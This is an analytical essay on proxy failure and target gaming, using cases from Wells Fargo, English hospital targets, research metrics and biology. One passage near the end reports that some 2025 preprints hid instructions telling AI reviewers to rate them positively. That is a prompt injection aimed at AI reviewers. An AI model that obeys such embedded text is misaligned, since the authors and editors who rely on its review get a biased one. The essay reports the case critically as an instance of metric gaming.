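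Commercial products add a second round of selection. The brain strengthens the habit of buying a snack or a cigarette, and the market rewards the firm whose version sells best. A firm can end up with a more habit-forming recipe by keeping the ones customers buy most often, even if it doesn't understand dopamine. John and colleagues see this as proxy appropriation, in which a failure inside the customer's brain serves the firm's goal of profit.

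If governments then step in, they and drug manufacturers do respond to each other's moves. When a government bans a synthetic drug by its chemical structure, a manufacturer can sell a slightly different molecule with similar effects, and the government has to extend the ban. The user's dopamine system is not part of this exchange, and it may respond to the new molecule much as it did to the old one.

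## What happens when targets are passed down an organisation?

A company that profits from its customers' habits also uses proxies to steer its own staff. John and colleagues imagine a company that seeks profit and judges its sales department by revenue, while the department judges its salespeople by the number of calls they make. Both proxies can fail. The sales department might inflate its revenue with an accounting trick, and salespeople might cut calls short to make more of them, even though they would sell more by staying on the line.

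According to the cascade claim, the risk of bankruptcy limits both hacks. It gives management reason to catch the accounting trick. Once the department can no longer fake its revenue, the head of sales has reason to stop the short calls, because they lose the department real sales. If the head of sales does nothing, the lost sales reduce profit and the company still risks bankruptcy.

John and colleagues contrast this market discipline with a story, probably untrue, about a Soviet nail factory that met its planners' targets by making nails that customers in a market would not have bought. When the planners rewarded the number of nails, the factory made millions of flimsy, useless ones. When they switched to rewarding weight, it made a single enormous nail.

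### What a chain loses before anyone cheats

Suppose five links connect a company's goal to the measure it uses for its most junior staff, and each measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the one above it. If the errors at the five links are independent, the correlations multiply:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

As targets are passed down an organisation, their correlation with the original goal can weaken even before anyone games them. Each manager who compares the measure below with the measure above finds a correlation of 0.9, which looks reassuring. But after five such links, someone who scores two standard deviations above average on the bottom measure will, on average, be only about 1.2 standard deviations above average on the goal. For the bottom measure to have a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, each link would need a correlation of about 0.98. The same arithmetic applies to any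 chain of proxies, including those in AI training.

| What happens at the five links | Correlation between goal and bottom measure |
|---|---|
| All at 0.9, independent errors | 0.59 |
| Gaming cuts one link to 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Gaming cuts every link to 0.7 | 0.17 |
| All at 0.9, errors cancel as far as possible | 1.00 |
| All at 0.9, errors add up as far as possible | −0.63 |

The first three rows assume independent errors. Under that assumption, gaming at a single link damages the whole chain, and the total effect is the same whether that link is near the top or the bottom.

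The last two rows show how much the result depends on whether the errors are independent. We can picture a correlation as the cosine of an angle, so a correlation of 0.9 is a turn of about 26 degrees. Five turns in the same direction add up to about 129 degrees, which is more than a right angle, so the bottom measure tends to fall when the goal rises. This could happen if each measure exaggerates the error of the one above. For example, revenue overstates the value of heavily discounted sales, and a count of signed contracts may favour the heaviest discounts. Errors can also cancel. If the department's measure accounts for refunds, which revenue leaves out, it may be closer to profit than revenue is.

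When every level of a real organisation works under the same rewards, I expect errors to add up more often than they cancel, because those rewards encourage the same shortcuts at each level.

### When a weaker incentive works better

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, offered an explanation for why so many companies pay fixed wages even when measured results are available. It holds even when the measures are good and employees respond strongly to bonuses. Most jobs involve several tasks, and a bank clerk who earns a bonus for each new account has less reason to spend time answering customers' questions. If answering them well matters but nobody can measure it, the bank may do better to pay no bonus. The argument assumes that the clerk will do a reasonable job for a fixed wage.

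*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) uses a multitask model to describe performance measures by two properties. Distortion is the mismatch between what raises the measure and what helps the company, and risk is variation in the measure that the employee does not control.

A simplified version shows why distortion calls for weaker incentives. Let m be the match between the actions that raise the proxy and the actions that help the company, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. An employee who earns a bonus at rate b puts in b units of effort, in whatever mix of tasks raises the proxy. This effort is worth mb to the company, but it costs the employee b²/2 in time and trouble, which the company has to cover in pay. The net benefit is therefore

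net benefit = mb − b²/2

which is highest when b = m.

| Match between proxy and goal | Best bonus rate | Net benefit at the best rate | Net benefit at a rate of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | −0.30 |

A strong incentive tied to a poor proxy is worse than no incentive. At a match of 0.2, the company would lose 0.30 by paying the full rate, and even the best rate would gain it almost nothing.

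The match differs from the correlation in the previous table. John and colleagues retell the story of Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer that paid its typists for each keystroke. The typists apparently tapped one key repeatedly during their lunch breaks. Before the scheme, keystrokes may well have correlated closely with useful typing. But the match was poor because typists could easily add keystrokes without typing anything useful, though they had no reason to do so until the company paid for keystrokes.

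These models also predict weaker incentives where results depend more on luck, but *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) reports that empirical research had not confirmed this. Individual cases do fit their separate prediction about distortion. At one large bank, for example, a bonus meant to get branch managers to satisfy their customers soon rewarded some of the least profitable branches.

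The models suggest that managers can respond to a failing proxy by attaching less money to it. For the cascade, the question is whether pressure from above leads them to do so.

### Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the American bank's independent directors commissioned from a law firm, describes how the retail division set targets for selling products such as current accounts and credit cards. The division's leaders wanted the number sold to grow every year. They passed the targets down to regions and then to branches, and ranked people against them at each level. They called some of the targets "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them.

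Bonuses, promotions and sometimes jobs depended on the results. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn an extra $250 a quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800. But employees who broke the rules blamed pressure from their managers more often than they blamed the bonuses, so cutting only the bonuses would have left much of the incentive in place.

Some Wells Fargo bankers held back accounts opened in December so that they would count towards a sales drive in January, and others opened accounts without the customer's permission. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*, the bank paid $185 million to settle investigations into practices that led staff to open as many as 2.1 million unauthorised accounts. It had dismissed about 5,300 employees for sales violations between January 2011 and March 2016.

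The bank used a second proxy to check the first. It tracked the share of new accounts that customers funded with more than a trivial amount, reasoning that people rarely fund an account they do not want. This share fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. From 2010, district managers who missed a minimum rate risked losing some of their incentive pay. But staff could fake this measure too, by moving a customer's money into a new account or by briefly depositing their own. Consultants later identified 1,534,280 accounts that might have involved such transfers. The head of the Arizona region advised a manager to stay just above the minimum of 87.5%, because insisting that customers fund every account would mean missing other sales.

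Here the regulator added a measure and the agents hacked it, as in a proxy treadmill. After 2013, the targets grew more slowly and the bank watched more closely for misconduct. The funding rate passed 95% by 2016, and allegations fell. This improvement fits the idea that pressure on the proxy had caused the trouble, but the closer scrutiny could also explain it.

The case is hard for the cascade claim to explain, because people above the branches had plenty of warning. An internal memo reported 63 cases of sales gaming in 2000 and projected 680 for 2004. In 2004 Carrie Tolstedt, who later ran the retail division, wrote that paying bankers for daily sales alone was "asking for trouble". The division kept its sales targets anyway, and the bank did not announce an end to them until September 2016, after settlements with federal regulators and the Los Angeles city attorney.

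Part of the explanation is that managers at Wells Fargo could gain from the hack. In John and colleagues' imaginary company, the hack hurts the head of sales, who depends on revenue that short calls reduce. At Wells Fargo, sales counted for about a third of what district managers needed to earn their incentive pay, so a fake account helped both the banker who opened it and the manager who should have stopped it. If a company passes roughly the same proxy down through every level, each manager can gain from hacks at the level below.

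Concern for profit also made the division's leaders reluctant to tighten quality rules, which they feared would reduce genuine sales. One witness said Tolstedt was "scared to death" that ending the January sales drive would hurt the whole year's figures. When the chief executive learned in 2013 that the division had dismissed about 1% of its staff for sales violations, he took this as a sign that nearly everyone was behaving well, although the figure covered only those the bank had caught.

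When targets are passed down, bad news also needs to travel back up. In May 2015, a presentation to the board's risk committee mentioned 230 dismissals but left out the much higher total the committee had asked for. The directors say they learned of the 5,300 dismissals only from the settlements. This account serves their interests, and Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, complained that their report largely ignored the board's central part in the scandal. The report does list three things the board should have done better, including demanding more detailed plans from management.

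In defence of the cascade, regulators and damage to the bank's reputation are arguably part of the constraint at the top, and they did eventually end the targets. But that took about 14 years from 2002, when the retail division had set up a task force on sales violations.

### English hospitals

Hospitals in England faced a chain of targets that had no market selection at the top. In the early 2000s, the Prime Minister's office and the Treasury set national health care targets, which about 600 organisations in the National Health Service (NHS) had to meet. From 2001 the government published a star rating for each organisation, based on about 50 kinds of target, and managers with poor results risked public shaming or dismissal. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) called the system "targets and terror".

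Reported waiting and response times improved sharply. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments. By the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did, although more people were using the departments. In 1999–2000, some ambulance services reached 40% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Once the target of 75% began to count towards their star ratings, the worst service reached nearly 70%.

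Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did not publish star ratings, so they offer a rough comparison with England. In March 2003, almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than a year for planned hospital treatment, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

Some of the gains reported in England were false. Investigators found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In one pattern, recorded responses jumped at eight minutes instead of declining fairly smoothly. Some emergency departments kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were sure of seeing them within four hours of entry. Others met a target for finding patients a bed by moving trolleys into hallways and calling them beds. In the studies that Bevan and Hood reviewed, between 7% and 33% of organisations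 had gamed a target.

Patient surveys provide a partial check on the official figures. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients had left within four hours, but only 77% of patients said they had. Poor memory or different ways of timing a visit might explain some of the gap. The share in the patient survey two years earlier was 69%, so if the two surveys are comparable, waits did get shorter, but by less than the official figures suggest. Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody could tell how much of the reported progress was genuine, because no one had audited the data systematically. The writer Nicholas Timmins was later more confident. He says there is "no doubt" that the system worked and that waits in England fell "sharply and steadily", in a passage that LSE, Bevan's university, quotes in an account of Bevan's research.

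Hospitals could also shorten waits by taking resources from care that no target covered. One major hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. Its records showed that 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, and this was probably an underestimate. This is a severe form of the multitask problem, since the measured and unmeasured appointments took up the same doctors' time. The star ratings were also a poor guide to care in general. A separate study found no relationship between a hospital's rating and the quality of its critical care for adults.

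Bevan and Hood argue that gaming can spread even among people who begin honestly, because they learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. They also suspect that ministers did not much want to look for gaming that might undermine an apparent success. In the Soviet Union, they note, the bodies that supervised factories cared about the same indicators as the factories did, and so tolerated or even encouraged false reports. The district managers at Wells Fargo were in a similar position. Checks are more likely to work if the people doing them gain nothing from a good score, which is one argument for random audits by outsiders.

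### Slow selection and the wrong goal

Even where a market does act at the top, it responds to a company's overall results. Suppose luck moves a company's profit margin by about 3 percentage points from year to year, and gaming lowers the margin by L points. As a rough guide, the loss stands out from luck once it is twice the uncertainty in the average margin, which takes

years needed = (2 × 3 / L)²

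A loss of 6 points can be detected after one year and a loss of 3 points after four years, but a loss of 1 point takes 36 years. By then the company will probably have changed its targets several times. Managers can find the problem sooner by looking inside the company, but investors who see only the total cannot. Even a large loss may not put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors use the same faulty proxy and lose the same amount.

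John and colleagues accept that markets may not have had time to correct new hacks. This weakens a common argument in economics that a business practice's survival is evidence that it is the best available. Survival is good evidence that a practice does not do large and rapid damage, but it tells us little about whether the practice does slow or minor damage. Bankruptcy also replaces a company with its rivals without repairing its proxies. John and colleagues mention a similar possibility in birds, where females' preference for extravagant ornaments may raise a species' risk of extinction.

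Even if selection were fast and precise, another problem would remain. The cascade keeps lower-level proxies close to the goal at the top, but a company's top goal is profit, which is itself only a proxy for what the company contributes to society. Suppose a factory can use a clean process that costs 100 or a dirty one that costs 90 and does 30 of damage to its neighbours. The dirty process saves the factory 10 but leaves society 20 worse off. A company with excellent internal proxies will find and adopt the dirty process sooner than a badly run one. John and colleagues discuss pollution as a case where profit fails as a proxy for welfare, and describe the usual remedy, a tax equal to the damage. With a tax of 30, the dirty process costs the factory 120, so it has reason to choose the clean one.

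John and colleagues call for much more theory and data on cascades in biology. Cascades in companies need them just as much, because the central example is an imaginary company. Researchers could test the claim by measuring how well each level's proxy tracks the one above in companies that face strong competition and companies that face little. If the claim is right, the proxies should track more closely where competition is stronger. The Wells Fargo case is a reason to also record whether managers at each level lose or gain when the staff below them cheat.

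## Do research metrics run on a treadmill?

Universities and research funders have no figure for the progress of science comparable to the profits that a company's owners can check. Milind Watve, an independent researcher, argues in a commentary on John and colleagues' paper that this leaves nobody at the top who can correct the proxies lower down. Drawing on Mario Biagioli and Alexandra Lippman, John and colleagues call the result an "academic proxy treadmill". If they are right, new measures should appear because researchers have hacked the old ones.

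### Paying for papers

In 1995 the Australian government added a count of publications to its formula for dividing research money among universities. Butler (2004) calculated in *What happens when funding is linked to publication counts?* that a refereed article was worth A$761 to a university in 1996 and A$3,307 by 2002. Butler reports in *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* that many universities passed the money on to the departments or individuals who had earned it. An article in *Nature* earned no more than one in an obscure refereed journal, so the formula favoured publishing more papers wherever they were easiest to place.

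Butler divided the journals in a large citation index into four groups by how often other papers cited their articles, then tracked Australian universities' share of each group. Between 1989–93 and 1996–2000, their share rose by 28% in the most-cited group, 15% in the second and 55% in the third, and doubled in the least-cited group. Australian hospitals, government agencies and the national research organisation CSIRO, which the formula did not cover, showed no turning point at that time. New universities accounted for less than a third of the extra output, and staff numbers were growing no faster than before.

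The effect on quality is harder to establish. A hypothetical university system starts with 100 papers in each of the four groups and grows at the rates Butler found. If papers in these groups receive an average of 8, 4, 2 and 1 citations respectively, the overall average falls from 3.75 to about 3.3, but total citations rise by a third. Whether the proxy has failed then depends on whether the government wanted better papers on average or more useful research in total.

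In *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003), Butler concluded that the citation impact of Australian research had declined. Australia had dropped from sixth to tenth among 11 rich countries, but that happened between 1988 and 1993, before the government began paying for publications. In 2017, Peter van den Besselaar, Ulf Heyman and Ulf Sandström repeated the analysis with longer time series in *Perverse effects of output based research funding*. They report that Australia improved both its share of publications and their quality, and that any effect of the funding on quality was positive.

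According to the summary in *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings* (2019), Butler replied that universities knew the policy was coming and had begun to respond early. She also denied that a paper in a low-impact journal is necessarily a poor one. Her first point is plausible, but it makes the timing much weaker evidence, because almost any earlier change could then count as anticipation. The two sides may also have been measuring different things. *Quantity versus quality in publication activity* (2023) finds that citation impact and journal prestige can relate to the number of publications in opposite ways.

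Norway paid universities more for publications in its higher tier of outlets. *Science of science* (2022) describes a comparison by Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch that found no fall in impact there and no shift towards weaker journals. *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* (2017) argues that the comparison's evidence contradicts its conclusions. The Australian case is therefore good evidence that researchers respond to a count, but only weak evidence that this made their work worse.

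Australia later tried to measure research quality with a national exercise that graded journals from A* to C. In 2011 the research minister, Kim Carr, dropped the grades because university managers were setting staff targets for publishing in the top journals. This is closer to a treadmill, because people's response to the measure led the government to abandon it.

### Impact factors and the h-index

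Eugene Garfield, who founded the citation index that Butler used, devised the journal impact factor to help choose which journals to include. A journal's impact factor for a given year is

citations that year to items from the previous two years / number of citable items from those two years

The impact factor's numerator includes citations to everything the journal published, but its denominator leaves out items such as editorials and letters. Suppose a journal publishes 10 long articles that receive 30 citations each, and 200 short commentaries that receive one each. The impact factor is 500/10, or 50, if the commentaries don't count as citable items, and 500/210, or about 2.4, if they do. Kapeller and colleagues point out in their commentary that *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* faces this problem. Its impact factor would fall if the index reclassified comments like theirs as full articles.

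Editors can also raise the numerator, the number of citations. In a 2012 survey by Allen Wilhite and Eric Fong, about one in five researchers in economics, sociology, psychology and business said a journal had pressed them to cite it more without identifying any gap in their paper. The index's owner began to suspend the impact factors of journals that cited themselves too much, and some journals then switched to citing one another. In 2013 the owner suspended four Brazilian journals for this. One editor explained that Brazil's government judged graduate programmes by the impact factors of the journals in which their students published.

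In 2005 the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the h-index, a measure for individual researchers. It is the largest number h for which h of a researcher's papers have at least h citations each. Someone whose five papers have 10, 8, 5, 4 and 4 citations has an h-index of 4. One more citation to each of the last two papers would raise it to 5, so a researcher who knows which papers are just below the threshold can gain that point with two self-citations.

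Italian academics had a reason to boost their metrics after a 2010 law required scientists who wanted to become professors to pass national thresholds based on their articles, citations and h-index. In 2019 Alberto Baccini, Giuseppe De Nicolao and Eugenio Petrovich compared Italy with the rest of the G10 group of rich countries from 2000 to 2016. They measured what share of the citations to a country's papers came from that country. Italy's share rose by about 8 percentage points between 2008 and 2016, roughly twice the average rise. Working with more foreign co-authors could also raise this share, but Italy had a low rate of international collaboration.

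Giovanni Abramo, Ciriaco Andrea D'Angelo and Leonardo Grilli later followed more than 15,000 individual Italian professors, so they could see who changed their behaviour, which a country's total cannot show. Self-citation rates rose by 9.5% on average after the rules came in, allowing for factors such as how many papers each professor had available to cite. This is a modest increase, which would take a professor from 20 self-citations in every 100 to about 22. The increase varied with how much a professor stood to gain. The evidence that the rules caused it is stronger than in the Australian case.

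Research metrics have inflated over the long run, but the cause is harder to establish. In 2019 Michael Fire and Carlos Guestrin analysed more than 120 million papers and found longer author lists, longer reference lists, shorter papers and more self-citation. They concluded that publication counts, citation counts and impact factors had become worse measures. But science also grew and became more collaborative over the same century, and the study had no comparison group unaffected by metrics.

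In 2021, Vladlen Koltun and David Hafner came closer to measuring the link between proxy and goal by checking how well the h-index matched scientific awards. The match had weakened substantially. They associated this with changes in authorship, because every member of a very large team gets full credit for its papers. Dividing each citation among a paper's authors restored much of the match. A large physics collaboration may need all its authors, so a metric can become less informative without anyone gaming it.

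Altmetrics, named in a 2010 manifesto, count online attention to research. The company Altmetric, for example, gives a news story 8 points, a blog post 5 and a social media post much less. Authors can buy or automate posts, so the company counts each account only once per paper, but someone with many accounts can still get round this.

### Bad methods without cheats

In 2016 Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath built a model of how poor methods could spread among honest scientists. Each laboratory in the model has a level of effort, e, which stands for the care it takes over each study. Careful laboratories finish fewer studies but report fewer false positives, which are effects that do not exist. The false positive rate is

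α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

where W is the laboratory's power, its chance of detecting an effect that does exist. The number of studies it completes is proportional to 1 − 0.2 log₁₀(e). The table applies these two equations to a field where one hypothesis in ten is true and W is 0.8.

| Effort | Studies completed | False positive rate | Positive results | Share of positive results that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
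| 75 | 63 | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 10 | 80 | 27% | 26 | 75% |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

If journals mostly publish positive results, the least careful laboratory publishes more than eight times as much as the most careful one. It also makes more true discoveries, about 8 compared with 5, but nobody can tell which of its findings are the true ones and which are the 60 false ones.

Selection then acts on the laboratories. Old ones close, and the most productive ones train students who set up new laboratories with similar methods, so effort falls and false findings multiply over the generations. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, stresses that the model "does not assume that anyone actively alters their methods in response to incentives". The scientists in the model are already honest, so teaching them to be honest would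 not stop the decline. Smaldino and McElreath found that having laboratories repeat each other's studies slowed the decline but did not stop it.

The model depends on scientists always being able to publish more by taking less care. It also leaves out any desire scientists have to do good work for its own sake. When Braganza added such a motive to his own model, it limited how far competition pushed people towards the proxy, though competition could still prevent them from fully pursuing their shared goal.

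Smaldino and McElreath also reviewed 60 years of studies of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences. The average chance of detecting a small effect was only 24% and had not improved, despite decades of warnings. This fits a system that does not reward care, but it is not direct evidence of a decline, because power did not fall.

Selection can also weaken the checks on a measure. In another commentary, Higgins and colleagues describe "proxy pruning", in which people discard evidence that is hard to interpret and keep the rest. Their example is the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, a 36-item test of social ability. Researchers routinely compare total scores between populations, but in a meta-analysis Higgins and colleagues cite, half the estimates of how consistently the items measured the same thing fell below the usual standard. Total scores are easy to publish, whereas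 working out what the test measures in each population is slow and may produce nothing publishable.

### Who gains from a weak metric

Watve argues that academic metrics last partly because several groups benefit from the same inflated number, a situation he calls proxy complementarity. When an author adds references to the journal they are submitting to, the journal gains citations and the author benefits from publishing in a more highly cited journal. Reviewers may also ask for citations to their own work. Universities and funders save time because they don't have to read a candidate's work. A university that benefits from its researchers' inflated citations has little reason to object, like the district managers at Wells Fargo.

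His second term, proxy exploitation, describes outsiders who profit from a metric. Publishers can charge more for a place in a prestigious journal, but they don't pay the academics who write and review the papers. Kapeller and colleagues put publishers' profit margins at 20% to 40%. They also describe a feedback loop in which large fields attract more researchers, who produce more citations, which make those fields look stronger to evaluators and attract still more researchers. Small fields with unusual ideas lose out, even when nobody cheats and no outsider exploits the metric.

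Watve calls the most serious stage a "predatory proxy", in which papers and grants come to count as scientific success in themselves. His example is research on type 2 diabetes, which he claims has attracted vast funding without reducing mortality. That claim is too strong, since a large trial published in 2015 found fewer deaths among patients with diabetes and heart disease who took the drug empagliflozin. His point that funders may mistake activity for progress does not depend on that claim.

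Paper mills, the most organised outsiders, sell authorship of fabricated or low-quality papers to people who need publications. In 2025 Reese Richardson and colleagues estimated that the number of suspected paper-mill products was doubling every 1.5 years, compared with about 15 years for scientific papers as a whole. At those rates, suspected paper-mill products would increase about a hundredfold in a decade, and all scientific papers by about 60%. Some of the apparent growth may come from better detection. The team also found that 45 editors at *PLOS ONE* had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30% of those it later retracted.

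Richardson and colleagues followed one Indian broker that advertised guaranteed publication in a changing list of journals. When indexes dropped a journal in response to fraud, the broker replaced it with others.

Language models have since made plausible papers easier to produce. In 2025, Suchak and colleagues counted formulaic studies that each used NHANES, a public American health survey, to link one factor to one disease. They found an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 in the first ten months of 2024. The timing suggests that AI tools helped, but the team could not show who or what wrote each paper. Some publishers then tightened their rules for studies based on public health data.

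Kusumegi and colleagues examined about two million preprints, papers that authors post before peer review. Researchers who seemed to have adopted language models then posted 24% to 89% more papers, depending on their field and background. Complex writing used to indicate a stronger paper, but among papers written with AI help it indicated a weaker one. In Spence's terms, polished prose stopped separating good work from bad once everyone could produce it easily.

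### Reform and its hacks

The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), published in 2013, asks institutions not to judge individual papers or researchers by the impact factors of journals. Its main objection is that a few articles usually collect most of a journal's citations, so the average is a poor guide to any one article, even if nobody cheats. In their reply to the commentaries, John and colleagues call this an open proxy failure, meaning that the measure was a poor fit from the start. In a closed failure, rewarding the measure makes the fit worse. The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), which grew out of a European agreement in 2022, goes further than DORA by asking its members to rely mainly on peer review.

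Many Chinese universities used to pay researchers cash for publishing papers, and in 2016 the average reward for one in *Nature* or *Science* was about $44,000. In 2020 two ministries ordered institutions to stop paying such bonuses and to judge researchers on a few representative works. The ministries also wanted at least a third of those works to appear in Chinese journals, so they were pursuing a national publishing policy as well as trying to stop abuse.

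Britain's assessment of university research has relied on peer review for decades, yet universities have still gamed it. In 2014 they could choose which staff to submit, so many left out people whose work might lower the average. For 2021, the organisers responded by requiring universities to submit everyone with significant responsibility for research. Some universities then excluded staff by moving them onto teaching-only contracts. For the current exercise, due in 2029, the organisers have stopped tying papers to named individuals. Peer review also has side effects that don't come from gaming. Baccini's *Value for money* cites evidence that an earlier British exercise held back multidisciplinary work in management studies.

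Some researchers now target reviewers too. In 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 preprints with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to be positive. The same year, the US National Institutes of Health limited each lead researcher to six grant applications a year, after some had used AI to submit more than 40 in a single round. There is still little evidence on whether researchers are gaming the newer narrative CVs, but these rely on well-written accounts of a person's work, which language models can produce easily.

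### Hacking, cost and new data

| Change | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Publication counts in funding formulas | Cost: reviewers have limited time |
| Impact factors used to judge people | Cost: nobody has to read the papers |
| The h-index | Convenience and easier access to citation data |
| Altmetrics | New data, and impatience with slow citations |
| Suspending journals for citing themselves or each other | Hacking |
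| DORA and CoARA | Mostly a poor fit from the start, with some hacking |
| China's 2020 rules | Hacking, and support for Chinese journals |
| New British rules on which staff count | Hacking |

The sequence from paper counts to altmetrics is therefore mostly not a treadmill. Hirsch wanted one number that combined how much people published with how often others cited it, and his reason for wanting it didn't depend on anyone having gamed earlier measures. The treadmill is much clearer in the rules for applying a measure, as with the Brazilian journals or the British staff contracts, where each side made at least one identifiable response to the other.

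New measures also seldom replace old ones. A researcher may have a publication count, an h-index and an altmetric score, and still want a paper in a journal with a high impact factor. Braganza calls it "lock-in" when a system persists although many of the people in it are dissatisfied, and gives the impact factor as an example. If only one university ignores the impact factor, it faces the same problem as Princeton did with its grades. DORA and CoARA try to avoid this by having many institutions change together, but signing a declaration takes far less work than reading every candidate's papers.

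## Does the theory explain these cases or only compare them?

John and colleagues ask whether their own cases share a mechanism or only look alike. Bacteria in a dish and money in a savings account can grow by the same equation, but studying bacteria doesn't teach us about banking. Newton's theory of gravity, by contrast, explains both a falling apple and the Moon's orbit, because the same force acts on both.

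To explain these cases, a theory must identify a mechanism that operates in all of them. It should also specify where that mechanism is absent, because a theory that fits everything explains little about any particular case. And it should predict something that economists, biologists and neuroscientists had not already predicted separately.

### One mechanism or several

John and colleagues accept that the physical mechanisms differ. A bounty works through money, a peahen's choice through inheritance, and cocaine through the connections between neurons. They propose a more abstract mechanism that draws on the psychologist B. F. Skinner's idea of "selection by consequences". An animal repeats the actions that brought rewards, much as a population keeps the traits that brought offspring. If rewards follow a proxy that can be raised in many ways, the easiest way should spread whether or not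 it serves the goal.

The theory excludes some cases. A gazelle that evolves to outrun cheetahs is in an arms race but not on a proxy treadmill, because a treadmill involves a signal and a receiver that interprets it.

In a commentary on the paper, Jonathan Bartlett of the Blyth Institute objects to treating the selection of actions and the selection of traits as the same process. A person can take a step because of where it will lead, whereas natural selection favours only what helps now. This difference affects which hacks appear. In another commentary, Mihnea Moldoveanu, a management scholar, describes a saleswoman who earns 10% on her first $1 million of sales in a quarter, 15% on the next million and 20% on the rest. If she sells $4 million evenly over a year, she earns $400,000. If she closes every sale in one quarter, she earns $650,000 but has to go without commission for the other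 three. A mutation that cut reproduction for three generations and raised it in the fourth would probably disappear before the gain arrived.

The cuckoo finch apparently cannot combine the two pigments that make an egg olive-green, whereas a human forger would mix them. So the shared mechanism gives researchers a reason to expect hacks in both settings, but they need the details of each to predict which hacks will appear and how soon.

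Bartlett also argues that selection can only keep or remove proxies that already exist, so something else must create them. John and colleagues do name sources of novelty in agents, including mutation and random exploration. They say less about how regulators come up with new proxies, although elaboration on a treadmill depends on regulators doing so.

### Whose goal?

The evolutionary biologist Peter Nonacs disputes two of the biological examples. The first is the peahen, whose true goal he thinks includes having attractive sons. John and colleagues can accept this and still speak of failure, because they always define failure relative to a particular regulator and its goal.

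Nonacs also disputes the example of the marsupial race to the teat, in which newborns develop strong forearms at the expense of other growth. He points out that a newborn gains nothing by winning a teat and then dying young, and that a female newborn may later be a mother herself. He concludes that selection should favor the best balance between strong arms and later health, which serves mother and young equally.

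An invented example suggests that it need not. Suppose a mother bears 18 young, has 13 teats, and loses half of the young that reach one. She raises 6.5 on average. A mutation then produces forearms that let a newborn beat any ordinary one to a teat, but it lowers later survival from 50% to 40%. If one parent carries a single copy, about nine of the young inherit it. All nine reach a teat and 3.6 survive. In an ordinary litter, a parent's ordinary copy of the gene would end up in only 3.25 survivors. The mutation therefore spreads, even though this mother raises only 5.6 young in total. Once every newborn has the mutation, each mother raises 5.2. If the goal is the number of young raised, the proxy has failed, even though every mother was once a newborn.

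Nonacs suggests paternity as a better example. A male bird could feed only his own chicks if they carried a mark that no other father could have passed on, but such marks seem to be rare. One reason may be that a male could kill a chick whose mark revealed a different father, so chicks may do better on average with no mark. This case fits poorly into John and colleagues' scheme, which describes agents that raise a proxy, not agents that never supply one.

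Pernu, the philosopher who commented on addiction, argues that words such as "goal" and "agent" are misleading if proxy failure is more basic than human intention. He instead describes a controller, a target, and a signal that carries information about the target to the controller. Engineers use adaptive control to steer a target under uncertain conditions. In proxy failure, the target also adjusts to the controller, and which of them is in control depends on the wider system an observer has in mind.

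John and colleagues say in an appendix to the original paper that words such as "goal" and "hack" are often metaphors, but that avoiding them would make the discussion "unnecessarily arduous". Changing the vocabulary would not remove the problem, because a control theorist still has to say what a controller is for. A thermostat, for example, can fail to keep a room at 20 degrees only because someone set it to 20 degrees. Pernu acknowledges that engineers have no single agreed framework for adaptive control, and that "adaptive" means something different in biology.

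The social psychologist José-Miguel Fernández-Dols thinks the problem often lies in the goal itself. He thinks the theory suits goals that people can test physically, such as a patient's survival, or that rules define, such as checkmate. Justice, safety and sanctity have no single measurable form, so no proxy could capture them. On his reading, even Hanoi's bounty served an impossible goal, that of building an ideal France in Asia. The new sewers were a perfect home for rats in a tropical climate, and he doubts that a better count of dead rats would have helped. This may explain why the rats survived, but it does not explain why some of them had no tails.

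The objection is stronger for research metrics. John and colleagues acknowledge that some goals are hard to define, and that the goal of a system such as academia may be a social agreement that changes over time. But unless people can agree on how to recognise good science, nobody can show that a metric has drifted from it. The dispute over Australia's publication counts had this problem.

Fernández-Dols adds that institutions can survive for centuries on an illusion of success. He gives the example of churches, which last even though following their rites does not guarantee sanctity. This is weak evidence against John and colleagues, because they already expect proxies to fail for long periods where little selection acts on the regulator.

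### Can the theory be wrong?

A theory can be testable even if its claims depend on a point of view. A train passenger is at rest relative to the seat and moving relative to the platform. Physicists can still test claims about speed because they state the frame of reference first and have rules for converting between frames. John and colleagues have no comparable rule for choosing a goal. Someone who chooses a goal after seeing the result can call the peacock's tail a failure by the standard of healthy offspring or a success by the standard of grandchildren, and no observation of peacocks will show which is right.

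Bartlett recommends a rule from the philosophers Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich. Under this rule, a process has an objective goal if the system must use energy to reach it and reaching it helps keep the system going. Eating clearly qualifies, but mate choice is less clear because it does nothing to keep the peahen herself alive. We also cannot tell from the rule whether a company exists for its owners or its customers.

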